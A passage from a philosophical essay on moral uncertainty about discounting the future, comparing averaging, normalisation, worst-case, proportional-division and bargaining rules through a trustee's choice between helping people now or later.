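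Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, keep more of the averaging rule. They wanted rules that an artificial agent could follow on behalf of people who disagree about ethics. Their *trimmed mean* orders the views' scores for each option, drops the highest and lowest scores up to a chosen amount of credence at each end, and averages the rest. View C still determines the result if the trustee trims 0.1 from each end, but drops out if she trims 0.2. Szabo and colleagues prove that the method prevents domination by views whose total credence is no more than the amount trimmed, but not by views whose total credence is higher.

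Their other rule uses the median score, so no group of views with less than half the credence can dominate. The trustee has exactly half her credence in view A, so the median for an everlasting clinic is 667, halfway between A's 333 and B's 1,000. Under this rule, she should help the 2,000 people now.

The median achieves this by ignoring stakes almost entirely. In the choice between helping 100 people today and 300 in fifty years, the scores for waiting were 67, 182 and 300. The median is 125, so she should wait. But if her credence in view A rose from 0.50 to 0.51, the median would drop to 67 and she should spend now, however much she would lose according to views B and C. Szabo and colleagues recognise this drawback and favour moderate trimming as a compromise. It is hard to see how to choose how much to trim without first deciding which views ought to matter.

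### Weighting credences unevenly

Ordinary averaging gives a view with twice the credence twice the influence. Ma (2025), in *Random Discounting and Assessment of Intertemporal Projects*, drops this assumption, because people in experiments tend to give small probabilities more weight than averaging allows. Ma ranks the possible discount rates from the most patient to the least and passes the cumulative probabilities through a curve:

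w(p) = 0.77p^0.44 / (0.77p^0.44 + (1 − p)^0.44)

On this curve, a credence of 0.01 in the most patient view gets a weight of about 0.09, and a credence of 0.2 gets about 0.29. When Ma applied the method to the discount rates that 2,160 economists gave Weitzman in a later survey, the combined rate declined much faster than under ordinary averaging.

The same happens to the trustee. Her momentary rate after a century falls to 0.36% instead of 0.55%, and the combined weight levels off at 0.29 instead of 0.20. This makes the problem of fanaticism worse, because it gives more influence to patient views with low credence. The experiments also only describe how people treat probabilities. They don't show that someone who is 1% confident in a moral view ought to treat it as if she were 9% confident.

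A cautious person might instead give small credences less weight. If she squared each credence, view C's 0.2 would count as 0.04. View C would still come to dominate, but later, because 4% of an unlimited total is still unlimited. As Baker notes, such adjustments stop fanaticism only if they reduce small probabilities to zero, and then they face the objection about doom and the penny.

### Accepting the result

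The trustee could accept the conclusion she reaches by averaging. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who would rather take their result as a reason to reject averaging, but accepting the conclusion is easier in the trustee's case than in most because she would be giving great influence to a view that has many defenders and that she thinks has a one-in-five chance of being right.

She would still need a way to compare infinite totals. On view C, a clinic that helps 10 people a year forever and one that helps 20 both have infinite value, so ordinary arithmetic gives her no reason to prefer the better clinic. Baker describes an extended number system that ranks 20 a year above 10, but it still makes a small chance of an infinite benefit better than any finite benefit. Baker argues that if she accepts this, the most urgent research would be to find the moral theories with the greatest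 stakes, which would soon lead her from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism.

She would also have trouble stopping at view C, because the proof of the lowest-rate result works for negative rates too, and on some views the weight of welfare rises with time. Suppose she has a credence of 0.01 in a weight that rises by 1% a year. After 300 years this view contributes as much to her combined weight as view C does, and from then on it contributes more. A view on which the weight rises by 2% a year would eventually overtake that one. Weitzman avoided the problem by assuming that no rate is negative, and Ma left out three negative answers from the economists' survey. A 0.1% yearly risk of extinction doesn't solve it either, because the weight rises faster than the chance of survival falls. If she has any credence in a steadily rising weight, accepting the result means following the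 view on which it rises fastest, even if she has hardly any reason to believe that view.

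## Setting a common scale for values with different time spans

The trustee has been assuming that a benefit today counts equally on all three of her views, but the views themselves don't require this. If she multiplied all of view A's scores by 20, view A would still rank every plan, and every gamble between plans, in the same order, but it would count 20 times as heavily in her average.

Apparent agreement between two moral views doesn't always give them a common scale. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with a form of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who have had less by taking the square root of each person's years of life. On both views, saving two identical people is exactly twice as good as saving one, but if the value of saving one is used as the common unit, the conversion rate between the views depends on who is saved. Giving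 a 16-year-old nine more years is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. Giving a 64-year-old nine more years is worth 9 on utilitarianism and about 0.54 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

Views with different time profiles always have this problem. If views A and C assign the same value to a benefit today, the values they assign to the same benefit in a hundred years must differ by a factor of 20. Matching them at year 100 instead moves that difference to today.

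### Equal today or equal in year 100

Suppose the trustee decides that her views agree about a benefit in year s. The weight of a benefit in year t on view i is then

exp(−rᵢ(t − s)) = exp(rᵢs) × exp(−rᵢt)

Moving the date of agreement from today to year s multiplies all of view i's scores by exp(rᵢs). For year 100, this multiplies view A's scores by 20.1 and view B's by 2.7, and leaves view C's unchanged.

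If the units are set equal today, a benefit in year 100 has a combined weight of 0.335, equivalent to an average discount rate of 1.1% a year over the century. If they are set equal in year 100, a benefit today counts for 0.5 × 20.1 + 0.3 × 2.7 + 0.2 = 11.06 times as much as one in year 100, equivalent to an average rate of ln(11.06)/100, or 2.4% a year.

| Length of time | Average yearly rate, units equal today | Average yearly rate, units equal at the end |
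|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.72% | 1.88% |
| 50 years | 1.41% | 2.15% |
| 100 years | 1.09% | 2.40% |
| 200 years | 0.71% | 2.66% |
| 500 years | 0.32% | 2.86% |

As T grows, the middle column approaches the lowest of her three rates and the right-hand column approaches the highest. When units are equal at the end, view A's term, 0.5 × exp(0.03T), eventually becomes much larger than the other two, so the average rate approaches 3% however small the credence in view A.

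The date at which the units are set equal can also change what she should do. If they are set equal today, helping 300 people in fifty years counts as much as helping 148 now, so she should wait instead of helping 100 now. If they are set equal in year 100, helping the 300 counts only as much as helping 80 now, so she should spend the money now. Any date after about year 53 reverses the decision, although neither plan does anything after year 50. Setting the units equal in year 100 has the same effect as setting them equal today and raising her credence in view A from 0.5 to 0.91.

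### The Weitzman-Gollier puzzle

Economists arrived at the same two answers when they asked how to discount at an unknown interest rate. In *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2009) describe a project that costs δ now and pays ε at date t. The return on capital will be rᵢ with probability pᵢ. People learn the true return just after they decide, and it then stays constant.

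Weitzman had averaged the present values of the later payment, so on his rule the project is worthwhile if

ε × Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−rᵢt) ≥ δ

Gollier had instead worked out what the cost would grow to by date t if someone invested it, and averaged that. On his rule, the project is worthwhile if

ε ≥ δ × Σᵢ pᵢ exp(rᵢt)

If the possible returns were 3%, 1% and zero, with probabilities equal to the trustee's credences, a project costing $1 would have to pay about $3 after a hundred years to pass Weitzman's test and about $11 to pass Gollier's. In 2004 Gollier wrote that he and Weitzman couldn't both be right and that he believed both were wrong.

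They resolved the puzzle together by asking how much an extra dollar is worth to the people who consume it. Write V₀ᵢ for the value of an extra dollar consumed now if the return is rᵢ, and Vₜᵢ for the value of one consumed at date t. If people plan their saving as well as they can, a dollar consumed now must be worth as much to them as the larger sum it would grow into:

V₀ᵢ = exp(rᵢt) × Vₜᵢ

The project raises expected value if ε × Σᵢ pᵢVₜᵢ is at least δ × Σᵢ pᵢV₀ᵢ. We can use the saving condition to rewrite this test in present or future dollars, and both versions give the same discount rate. The rate declines towards the lowest possible return, as Weitzman said. His original formula is exactly right if value grows with the logarithm of consumption, because people then consume the same amount today whatever the return will be.

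Freeman (2009), in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, reaches a similar conclusion for a planner who is indifferent to risk but wants to spread consumption evenly over time. In his model, saving makes people richer on average, but the savings grow most when later people are already rich and extra money helps them least. Gollier's original rule is based on the amount of money, not how much it helps people, so following it can mean rejecting projects that make people better off.

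### Why the economists' answer doesn't settle the moral question

This resolution would be convenient for the trustee because it supports the result she gets by setting units equal today, but it depends on two things she doesn't have.

Gollier and Weitzman's model uses the same measure of value whatever the return turns out to be, and that measure already includes pure time preference. The trustee is uncertain about the measure itself, so she has a separate one for each view. She can multiply any of these measures by 20 without changing the view it represents. She would therefore have to decide how the measures compare before she could write down the sum that Gollier and Weitzman rearrange.

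The argument also needs people to adjust their consumption to the true return. A high return makes later people richer, so an extra dollar is worth less to them, whereas a high rate of pure time preference makes nobody richer. The trustee also can't expect anyone to announce tomorrow which moral view is true so that everyone can replan.

Once she has set units equal today, she gets the same answer whether she calculates in present or future terms. In present terms she compares 148 people with 100, and in year-50 terms she compares 300 with 203, so she should wait either way. The answers conflict only if she changes how she compares the views, and how to compare them is a moral question.

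Freeman also discusses an earlier proposal by Cameron Hepburn and Ben Groom, in which the discount rate depends on an "evaluation date". Both rules are special cases of this proposal. He objects that it offers no way to tell which date is appropriate. Economists can avoid this problem by looking at the value of consumption, but the trustee needs a reason to choose a date.

### What the views have in common

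The most promising reason is that her views differ on only one issue. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this makes some moral views seem easy to compare. If one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another counts all sentient creatures, it is natural to suppose that saving a human matters equally on both. Views A, B and C differ only in how much weight a benefit loses through delay, so it is natural to suppose that they give equal weight to a benefit delivered today.

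The same reasoning suggests setting the views equal at a different date when a claim fades from a past event. If a judge is unsure whether the family's claim to its field has been fading since 1950, she should give the claim the same weight under both views on the day of the seizure. Setting the weights equal in 2026 would make the seizure about ten times as serious if such claims fade as if they don't.

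The argument is weaker if closeness in time adds something to a duty. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who gives extra weight to her family and friends and then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that special relationships add nothing, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she has a special relationship with everyone, so strangers matter more. She would rank her options the same way in both cases, but much more would be at stake in the second.

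Lloyd's analogy between closeness in time and friendship raises this problem for time profiles. Someone who accepts the analogy could say that Lloyd's view and the equal-weight view share a general duty to everyone, and that Lloyd's view adds a further duty to people who live sooner. The two views would then agree about people in the remote future. If they do, and Lloyd's profile declines at 3% a year from 1 today to a floor of 0.01, helping someone today matters 100 times as much on Lloyd's view as on the equal-weight view.

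This makes a large difference to someone who divides her credence between the two views and must choose between helping 100 people now and 300 in fifty years. If the views agree about today, she should help the 100 now only if her credence in the fading view is above about 87%. If they agree about the remote future, 6% is enough. The trustee's own views don't raise this difficulty, because steady decline has no floor. But anyone who accepts Lloyd's reason for discounting should think about which comparison fits it.

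The trustee might be unsure whether her views agree about today or about year 100. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a person who doesn't know how two theories compare should divide her credence among versions of a theory with higher and lower stakes. This is sensible, but the trustee still needs a common scale, because she has to decide which view's stakes stay the same across the possible comparisons before she can average over them. If she holds view C's stakes fixed and lets the others vary, a credence of about 18% in the year-100 comparison is enough to make her spend the fund now, but if she holds view A's stakes fixed instead, she needs about 81%.

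### Giving each view an equal say

Another approach is to choose the scale so that no view has an unfair advantage. MacAskill and colleagues motivate it with average and total utilitarianism. If the scale makes the two agree about a world of one person, total utilitarianism determines nearly every real decision about population, whereas average utilitarianism does if they agree about a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people. Similarly, making the trustee's two views agree at an early date favours her patient view, and a late date favours her impatient one.

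Ted Lockhart proposed that the gap between the best and worst options should be the same on every view. Suppose the worst possible plan produces nothing and the best produces one unit of benefit every year for 10,000 years. The best plan is then worth about 33 on view A, 100 on view B and 10,000 on view C. To equalise these totals, the trustee divides each view's scores by its own total and then averages:

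weight of year t = 0.5 × exp(−0.03t)/33.3 + 0.3 × exp(−0.01t)/100 + 0.2/10,000

For a benefit this year, view A has 83% of the weight, view B almost 17% and view C about 0.1%. View B overtakes view A after 80 years, and view C overtakes view B only after about 500 years. If the units are instead set equal today, view C has the greatest influence from about year 41.

Lockhart's rule ignores how a view scores the options between its best and worst. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, a woman has credence 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying and 0.99 in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. The rule makes a lie as bad on the first view as that outcome is on the second, so it forbids her to lie to a murderer to save her family. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the *variance*, the average squared distance of a view's scores from their mean.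 An absolutist view puts nearly all options at one of two extremes, so equalising the variance reduces that view's influence.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give two arguments for normalizing by variance. A view on which all options are equally good has no influence on a decision, so they measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from being all equal. With ordinary straight-line distance, this measure depends only on the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. They also argue that a small increase in credence in any view should produce the same expected improvement in the resulting decisions, measured on that view's own terms. Only normalizing by variance achieves this. But a different measure of distance supports Lockhart's rule, and counting only how often a view changes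 the decision supports another rule.

For the trustee, the effect of equalising variance depends on which plans are possible. If plans differ only in the size of a constant annual benefit lasting 10,000 years, the standard deviations are proportional to the totals, so the weights are the same as before. If instead the benefits vary independently from year to year, good and bad years partly cancel out. The standard deviations are then in the ratio 4.1 to 7.1 to 100, and view C overtakes view B after about 305 years.

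| How the views compare | View A's share of the weight this year | Number of people today that 300 in fifty years count as | What to do with the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal today | 50% | 148 | Wait |
| Equal in year 50 | 76% | 102 | Wait |
| Equal in year 100 | 91% | 80 | Spend now |
| Equal totals | 83% | 86 | Spend now |
| Equal variance, independent years | 73% | 99 | Spend now |

### The horizon and the list of options

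The equal totals in the table depend on stopping the count after 10,000 years. If the trustee stopped after a million, view C would overtake view B after about 960 years instead of 500. If she never stopped, view C would have an infinite total and therefore no influence on what she does about any particular year. This is the opposite of ordinary averaging, where a view with unlimited stakes determines the decision.

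If she uses a horizon shorter than about 190 years, her decision reverses, because equalising the totals then favours waiting. She could base the horizon on how long humanity is likely to survive, which is at least a factual question. But then the importance of helping people in fifty years, compared with helping people now, would depend on the chance of extinction thousands of years later, and it is hard to see why it should.

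She could avoid distant horizons by considering only the plans available to her. But with just two plans, equalising either the range or the variance makes the gap between them the same size on every view. This removes all information about stakes. Since she has credence 0.5 in views that favour spending and 0.5 in views that favour waiting, the two plans tie.

Adding a third plan breaks the tie, even if nobody would choose that plan. Equalising variance favours waiting if she adds the option of doing nothing, but favours spending now if she adds a plan that would harm 1,000 people in a hundred years. The harmful plan is the worst option on all three views, but it is so much worse on B and C that their preference for waiting is small by comparison.

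MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept this dependence on the available options, partly because a person can list the options in front of her but can't survey every possible one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalise across all the decisions a person might face. They show that using only the available options can produce cycles, in which a person should choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and that it prevents any decision from mattering more on one view than on another. Their own method is harder to apply, since the trustee would have to say how likely she was, before learning anything about the world, to face each possible decision.

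*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a researcher who worked with the three of them, reports that irrelevant options cause problems for every normalisation that avoids clearly inferior choices and doesn't let one view dictate the result. Its author thinks their search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense". The trustee can set units equal at a particular date without knowing which plans are available, so adding a useless plan doesn't change her comparison.

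### Whether equal say is the right aim

Moral theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues note that Andrew Sepielli made this objection to Lockhart. If a view implies that little is at stake, a faithful calculation should reflect that. They give the example of the physicist Edward Teller, who suggested before the first atomic test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody would have been justified in treating the end of the world as a smaller loss just to stop Teller's hypothesis from dominating the decision.

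Equal say also has strange consequences when someone changes her mind. In another of their examples, a utilitarian who counted only humans comes to believe that animals matter too. Under Lockhart's rule, the value of 100 human lives then falls from 100 to 20. Similarly, if totals are equalised over 10,000 years and the trustee moves from view A to view C, she would have to conclude that a headache today matters only one three-hundredth as much as she had thought, even though she has learned only that future headaches matter more than she had thought.

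MacAskill and colleagues therefore reserve variance for theories that have no true comparison. That may be right, but the trustee's three views are so similar that they probably do have a true comparison. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that a person who knows how her views compare might still use variance to rescale them, so that extreme views don't control her choices. Equal say would then be her protection against fanaticism, and she should compare it with other remedies for that problem.

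On this evidence, setting units equal today is the best choice for views that differ only in how quickly welfare loses moral weight with distance from the present. This choice depends on a claim about what those views share, and someone who discounts for Lloyd's reasons could reasonably reject that claim.

### Starting from the decision-maker's desires

Makins's method of scoring plans by the decision-maker's desires is meant to avoid comparing the views' own scores at all. It averages her desires across the views:

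ED(plan) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × d(plan | Tᵢ)

Here d(plan | Tᵢ) is how strongly she desires the plan on the supposition that Tᵢ is true. All these desires belong to one person, so Makins thinks they already share a scale. The method also works for views that have no scores. Someone unsure whether honesty is an absolute duty can imagine that it is, and then ask how much she would want to tell a friend the painful truth about his singing.

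Suppose, using invented figures, that the trustee's desire to help 100 people now would have a strength of 10 on every view, while her desire to help 300 in fifty years would have a strength of 7 on view A, 15 on B and 18 on C. Waiting then averages 11.6 and spending 10, so she should wait. But if she became convinced of view A, she might feel the needs of people now much more urgently, and her desires on that view might be 25 for spending and 17 for waiting. Spending would then average 17.5 and waiting 16.6, so she should spend. The method gives a definite answer in both cases, but the answer depends on her temperament as well as her moral views.

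The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that desires under different suppositions are comparable. He thinks a supposition is a standpoint for evaluating things, and that a person can compare only things she evaluates from the same standpoint. Makins replies that people make such comparisons all the time, as when someone wants to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is raining. He also notes that people have no trouble comparing how likely one thing is under one supposition with how likely another is under a different one. This seems right about such cases, though it is much easier to imagine rain than to imagine that future people matter less.

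A more serious difficulty concerns people who want their desires to match what matters. Makins offers a theory of how to pursue one's ends, and he says that such a theory can't require any particular level of moral commitment. But if the trustee wants to do exactly as much for future people as morality recommends, she must know how the stakes on views A and C compare before she can tell how strongly to desire a plan on one view relative to the other. Her desires would then depend on the comparison that Makins hoped to avoid.

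The trustee's desires could also be distorted. MacAskill and colleagues reject a proposal to compare theories by how strongly a person would be disposed to blame someone if each were true. They point out that the person might find one theory so depressing that all her dispositions became weaker, which has nothing to do with the theory's stakes. Similarly, if the trustee can't vividly imagine people in 2126, she may want to help them less than people today, even while supposing that view C is true. Her score for view C would then include a discount that view C rejects.

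## Dividing resources or bargaining instead of averaging

To average, the trustee has to compare how much is at stake on views A, B and C, and people could reasonably dispute any such comparison. Other rules avoid the comparison or rely on it less, but they differ greatly in how they treat a value that fades quickly and one that lasts.

### Following the most credible view

The simplest rule is to act on the view with the highest credence. For the trustee, that is view A, so she should spend the fund now. View C, which dominates the distant future under averaging, then has no influence.

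The rule is very sensitive to how a person divides up her views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat this as one of its main problems in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Suppose the trustee realises that her credence in view A is split between fading at 2.9% and fading at 3.1%, with 0.25 in each. View B, at 0.3, is now her favourite, so under the rule she should wait, though her beliefs have hardly changed. Someone who spreads her credence evenly over a range of rates has no favourite.

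She could instead choose the option that is most likely to be best. Splitting view A then makes no difference. But Lloyd objects to both rules in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, using a choice between three options. One view, with credence 0.51, scores them 10, 9 and −10, and the other scores them −10, 9 and 10. Both rules pick the first option over the second, even though the first has a 49% chance of being terrible and the second is nearly as good as the best option on either view.

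### Judging by the worst case

Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, study how to choose between streams of benefits when people disagree about the discount rate. A very cautious approach is to rank one stream above another only if it is better at every rate under consideration. On this approach, if the fund could help 500 people in fifty years, the trustee should wait, because even on view A they count as much as 112 people today. If it could help only 300, the approach doesn't settle whether she should wait.

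The worst-case rule always gives an answer. It scores a stream at each discount rate and keeps the lowest score:

U(x) = the minimum, over every δ in D, of (1 − δ) × Σₜ δᵗ × xₜ

Here xₜ is the benefit in year t, δ is the fraction of its weight that a benefit keeps with each year of delay, and D is the set of values of δ under consideration. The factor (1 − δ) scales the scores so that a constant yearly benefit gets the same score for every δ.

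The choice of scale matters here as much as it does for averaging. If the trustee sets units equal today, helping 100 people now scores 100 on every view, and helping 300 in fifty years scores 67 at worst, so she should spend now. On Chambers and Echenique's scale, she should wait. Their rule doesn't allow a discount rate of exactly zero, but if view C discounts at 0.1%, it gives both plans their lowest scores, 0.10 for spending now and 0.29 for waiting. The scores are low because, on this scale, a patient view gives little weight to any single benefit.

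Chambers and Echenique also identify the axioms behind each rule. Averaging satisfies *translation invariance*: if one stream is at least as good as another, it remains so when the same benefits are added to both. The worst-case rule guarantees this only if the added benefit is the same in every period. However, it satisfies *stationarity*: if replacing a constant stream with another stream is worthwhile now, it is also worthwhile after a delay. Averaging across several rates violates stationarity. Under the trustee's combined weights, a project that costs 100 now and returns 150 after fifty years isn't worthwhile, but the same project started a century from now is.

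Giving up translation invariance has odd results. In an example from Chambers and Echenique, δ is either 1/5 or 4/5. One unit of benefit in the second period beats two units in the third, but the ranking reverses if both streams also contain five units in the first period. Without the early benefit, the delayed stream gets its lowest score when δ is 1/5. Adding the early benefit means that both streams get their lowest scores when δ is 4/5, and at that value the larger, later benefit scores higher. A person who followed this rule could therefore reverse her choice between two future plans because of a benefit she will get either way.

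The worst-case rule also ignores credences, so a discount rate that the trustee considers almost certainly wrong can determine her decision merely by being in D. A third rule that Chambers and Echenique derive is more useful to her. It calculates an average with each of several weightings of the discount rates and uses the lowest. Suppose the trustee is sure only that her credence in view A should be between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest divided between B and C as before. With units equal today, waiting is worth as much as helping at least 132 people now, so she should wait.

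### Dividing the fund by credence

Someone with money to give away can divide it among several plans. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine Jane, who can't decide between a moral theory that favours deworming distant children and one that favours her local soup kitchens. They think she should split her donations in proportion to her credence in each theory. As an example of a large donor doing something similar, they cite the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has divided its money among "worldviews" it finds plausible.

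Averaging rarely recommends such a split. In Lloyd's version, a banker has credence 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar for global health does five times as much good as a dollar for future generations, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives h% of her money to global health, the average score is 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when she gives it everything. The same would be true if her credence in the first theory were only 0.51. Averaging can favour a split if each extra dollar does less good than the last, but the shares would match her credences only by coincidence.

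Under proportional division, the trustee would spend half her fund now, which is best on view A, and invest the other half, which is best on views B and C. She would help 50 people today and 150 in fifty years. On each view, this result falls between the best and the worst. By her combined weights, it is worth as much as helping 124 people today, compared with 148 if she invests the whole fund.

The trustee would spend a quickly fading value's share early and keep the rest for the longer-lived values. She would have to track what she had spent on each value, because if she divided the remaining fund by credence again each year, half of it would go to view A every time, and after five divisions only about 3% of the original fund would be left for the future.

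The appeal of splitting may be just a bad habit. Lloyd reports that investors offered four bond funds and one share fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar people offered the reverse put four-fifths into shares. He grants that this looks irrational, but says his intuition about moral theories survives reflection much better. That is a weak defence, since people who disagree with him may report the opposite.

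His better argument is that the long-run case for averaging doesn't apply to moral views. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die will almost certainly do best in the long run by maximising expected value, because good and bad luck even out. Errors about morality don't even out in this way, because if view C is right about one decision, it is right about every decision of the same kind. This removes one reason for averaging, but it doesn't show that the shares should equal the credences.

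### Letting the views trade

Simply dividing money between theories can waste it. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is evenly torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favours a contraception programme. If she funds both programmes equally, their effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If she spends all her money on malaria nets instead, the result is worth 3 on both.

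Lloyd's *property rights theory* allows for such agreements. Each moral view has an imaginary representative, who is certain that the view is true and owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it. The representatives can spend their shares in any way open to the person and can make contracts with one another. The person should do whatever results from their spending and contracts.

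The contracts can cover future decisions. Lloyd imagines someone with 100 units of a resource now and another 100 later, who divides her credence equally between two theories. One theory places the most value on a cause she can fund only now, and the other on a cause she can fund only later. If each representative separately buys what their theory ranks highest at each date, the outcome is worth 750 according to both theories. If the first representative controls all of the resource now and the second controls all of it later, the outcome is worth 1,100 according to both.

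Several contracts may benefit everyone, so the theory needs a way to choose one. Lloyd tentatively proposes taking all the efficient contracts that leave nobody worse off, having each representative rank them, and picking the one that the least satisfied representative ranks highest. This method uses only each view's own ranking, so multiplying all of one view's scores by a hundred would make no difference.

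Some choices can't be divided. A government can't bury the same nuclear waste in a cheap store that lasts 300 years and in an expensive one that lasts 10,000. Lloyd gives each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that representative's view, and lets them make agreements before the draw. In his case with three options, the lottery would be worth about 0 on either view, so both representatives agree on the middle option, which scores 9. If they can't agree, the draw decides. Kaczmarek and colleagues also suggest that the person could then take the option with the best chance of winning. This avoids leaving a grave decision to luck, but a long-lived value with a credence of 0.2 would lose every indivisible choice in which its representative had nothing to trade.

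### A loan between a short-lived and a long-lived value

Values that last for different lengths of time give the representatives an obvious reason to trade. Suppose the trustee had equal credence in views A and C and none in B, and that the two views also favoured different causes. View A favours a hospice, and the importance of its work fades at 3% a year from the present. View C favours an ancient wood, whose importance never fades. Neither view gives any weight to the other's cause. (If both views counted the same people's welfare, it wouldn't matter whose share paid for it, and a loan would change nothing.)

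The trustee receives £100,000 now and another £100,000 in year 50, and must spend each sum when it arrives. Each representative has £50,000 now and £50,000 in year 50. On view A, the later £50,000 is worth only about £11,000 now, so A's representative gains by selling it to C's representative for £30,000 today.

| | Spent now | Spent in year 50 | Total on the view's own terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice (view A), no loan | 50 | 50 | 61 |
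| Wood (view C), no loan | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Hospice (view A), with loan | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Wood (view C), with loan | 20 | 100 | 120 |

The fading cause gets most of the early money and the lasting cause gets all of the late money. A's representative borrows 30 and repays 50, at an interest rate of about 1% a year. That rate is cheap for a view that discounts at 3% and profitable for one that doesn't discount. Lending any amount between 11 and 50 in return for the later 50 would benefit both sides, and Lloyd's method gives the midpoint, about 31.

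The size of the gains depends on nobody being able to invest. If money tripled in fifty years, as it does in the trustee's original problem, C's representative could turn 17 today into 50 without A's help, so would pay no more than 17 for A's later share. The loan would still benefit both sides, but only at a price between 11 and 17.

### How the loan can fail

The first danger is that the trustee may default in year 50, when she has to redirect money from the hospice to the wood, perhaps just as the hospice is about to close. Nobody can sue her on behalf of a moral view, whereas a court would enforce a contract between two charities. She may also have changed her mind about the bargain by then, because a view on which fading starts from the present will give the hospice full weight again. A foundation with separate budgets and managers for each cause is in a better position, since the managers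 can insist on repayment.

Circumstances may also change so that the second payment never arrives, and C's representative would then have given up 30 for nothing. If the chance that it arrives is only 60%, the promise of 50 is worth 30 on view C, so the loan on those terms no longer benefits the wood.

The trustee's credence in view A may also change, say to 0.8 by year 50. Lloyd thinks her past credences shouldn't bind her. She should act on the contracts the representatives would have made if she had always had her present credences and evidence. C's representative would then have had only 20 to lend, and by Lloyd's method would have bought about 51 of A's later 80. So in year 50 the wood should get about 71 instead of everything, and the hospice about 29.

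This seems reasonable for credences, but Lloyd applies the same rule to evidence about facts, where it causes more problems. In one of his examples, there is a 20% chance that a second batch of money will arrive, and the outcome would be very bad according to one theory if the other theory's representative spent half of it freely. The representative of the first theory therefore gives up influence now in return for control of about 25 extra units if the money comes. But if it does come, the trustee has to act as if everyone had always known that it would, and the protection shrinks to about 5 units, which makes it hard for representatives to insure against such events.

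### Bargaining without property

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use bargaining without giving anyone property. They adapt a standard solution by the mathematician John Nash, and choose the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here uᵢ is the option's score on view i, pᵢ is the credence in that view, and dᵢ is the view's score at the *disagreement point*, the outcome if the bargainers failed to agree. Multiplying all of a view's scores by 100 doesn't change which option wins. Splitting view A into two identical halves doesn't either, so this method avoids the problem with following a favourite view.

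Kaczmarek and colleagues use a version of the formula without the exponents, because credence already determines how much each representative owns. They call the difference unimportant for their purposes, but without the exponents the outcome again depends on how a person counts her views. If the trustee counted view A as two identical views with credence 0.25 each, the price of A's later money would rise from about 31 to 37.

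The main difficulty for Greaves and Cotton-Barratt is the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. When a union and an employer fail to agree, there is a strike, but nothing in particular happens when one person's moral views fail to agree, so the theorist has to choose a disagreement point. That choice can determine the result, as it does in the case of the trustee's original fund. The trustee has her usual credences in A, B and C, and she may divide the money between helping people now and helping three times as many in fifty years.

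| Disagreement point | What the trustee should do |
|---|---|
| The worst available result for each view | Spend half now |
| A lottery in which each view's chance of deciding equals its credence | Spend half now |
| Nobody gets any help | Wait with everything |
| An existing plan to spend everything now | Spend everything now |

In the last case, any change to the plan would be worse on view A, so its representative can block every proposal. If nobody gets any help, view A has the weakest position. Spending everything now raises view A's score only from 67 to 100, but lowers view C's from 300 to 100.

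Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would accept any disagreement point that led to a satisfactory theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues think the comparison with a market gives them a principled one, in which representatives who don't agree each spend their own share. This is tidier, but they now have to explain why the shares should equal the credences.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that their model explains why people like to split donations. If results are proportional to spending, the model ranks dividing a fund equally and tossing a coin for all of it equally, since both are equally good on average according to every view. They suspect that few people who want to split would be just as happy to toss the coin.

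Another problem is that the model's result can depend on whether choices are made separately or together. In their example, Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more. If she treats the choices separately, then under the model she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, so each choice follows the theory that gives it more weight.

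The loan depends on the same thing. If the trustee treats the two payments as separate decisions, the hospice and the wood each get half of both, and the gains from trade disappear. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person should consider together all the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both her choices at once, but it is much less clear that a trustee can decide now what somebody will do with a payment in fifty years. If the trustee can't, the loan isn't one of her options.

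In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining to be worse than rescaling each view's scores according to their spread and then averaging across views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) leave open which method is better.

### Can a moral view own anything?

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) presents this kind of internal bargaining as a metaphor. A moral view has no interests, so nobody is cheated if its imaginary representative lends money and never gets it back. It is an open question how much of the theory holds without the metaphor.

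The argument for trading largely still holds, because the case for the loan doesn't require a lender or a borrower. The trustee can compare two plans for her money and see that one is better on both view A and view C, which is a good reason to choose it whatever she thinks about representatives.

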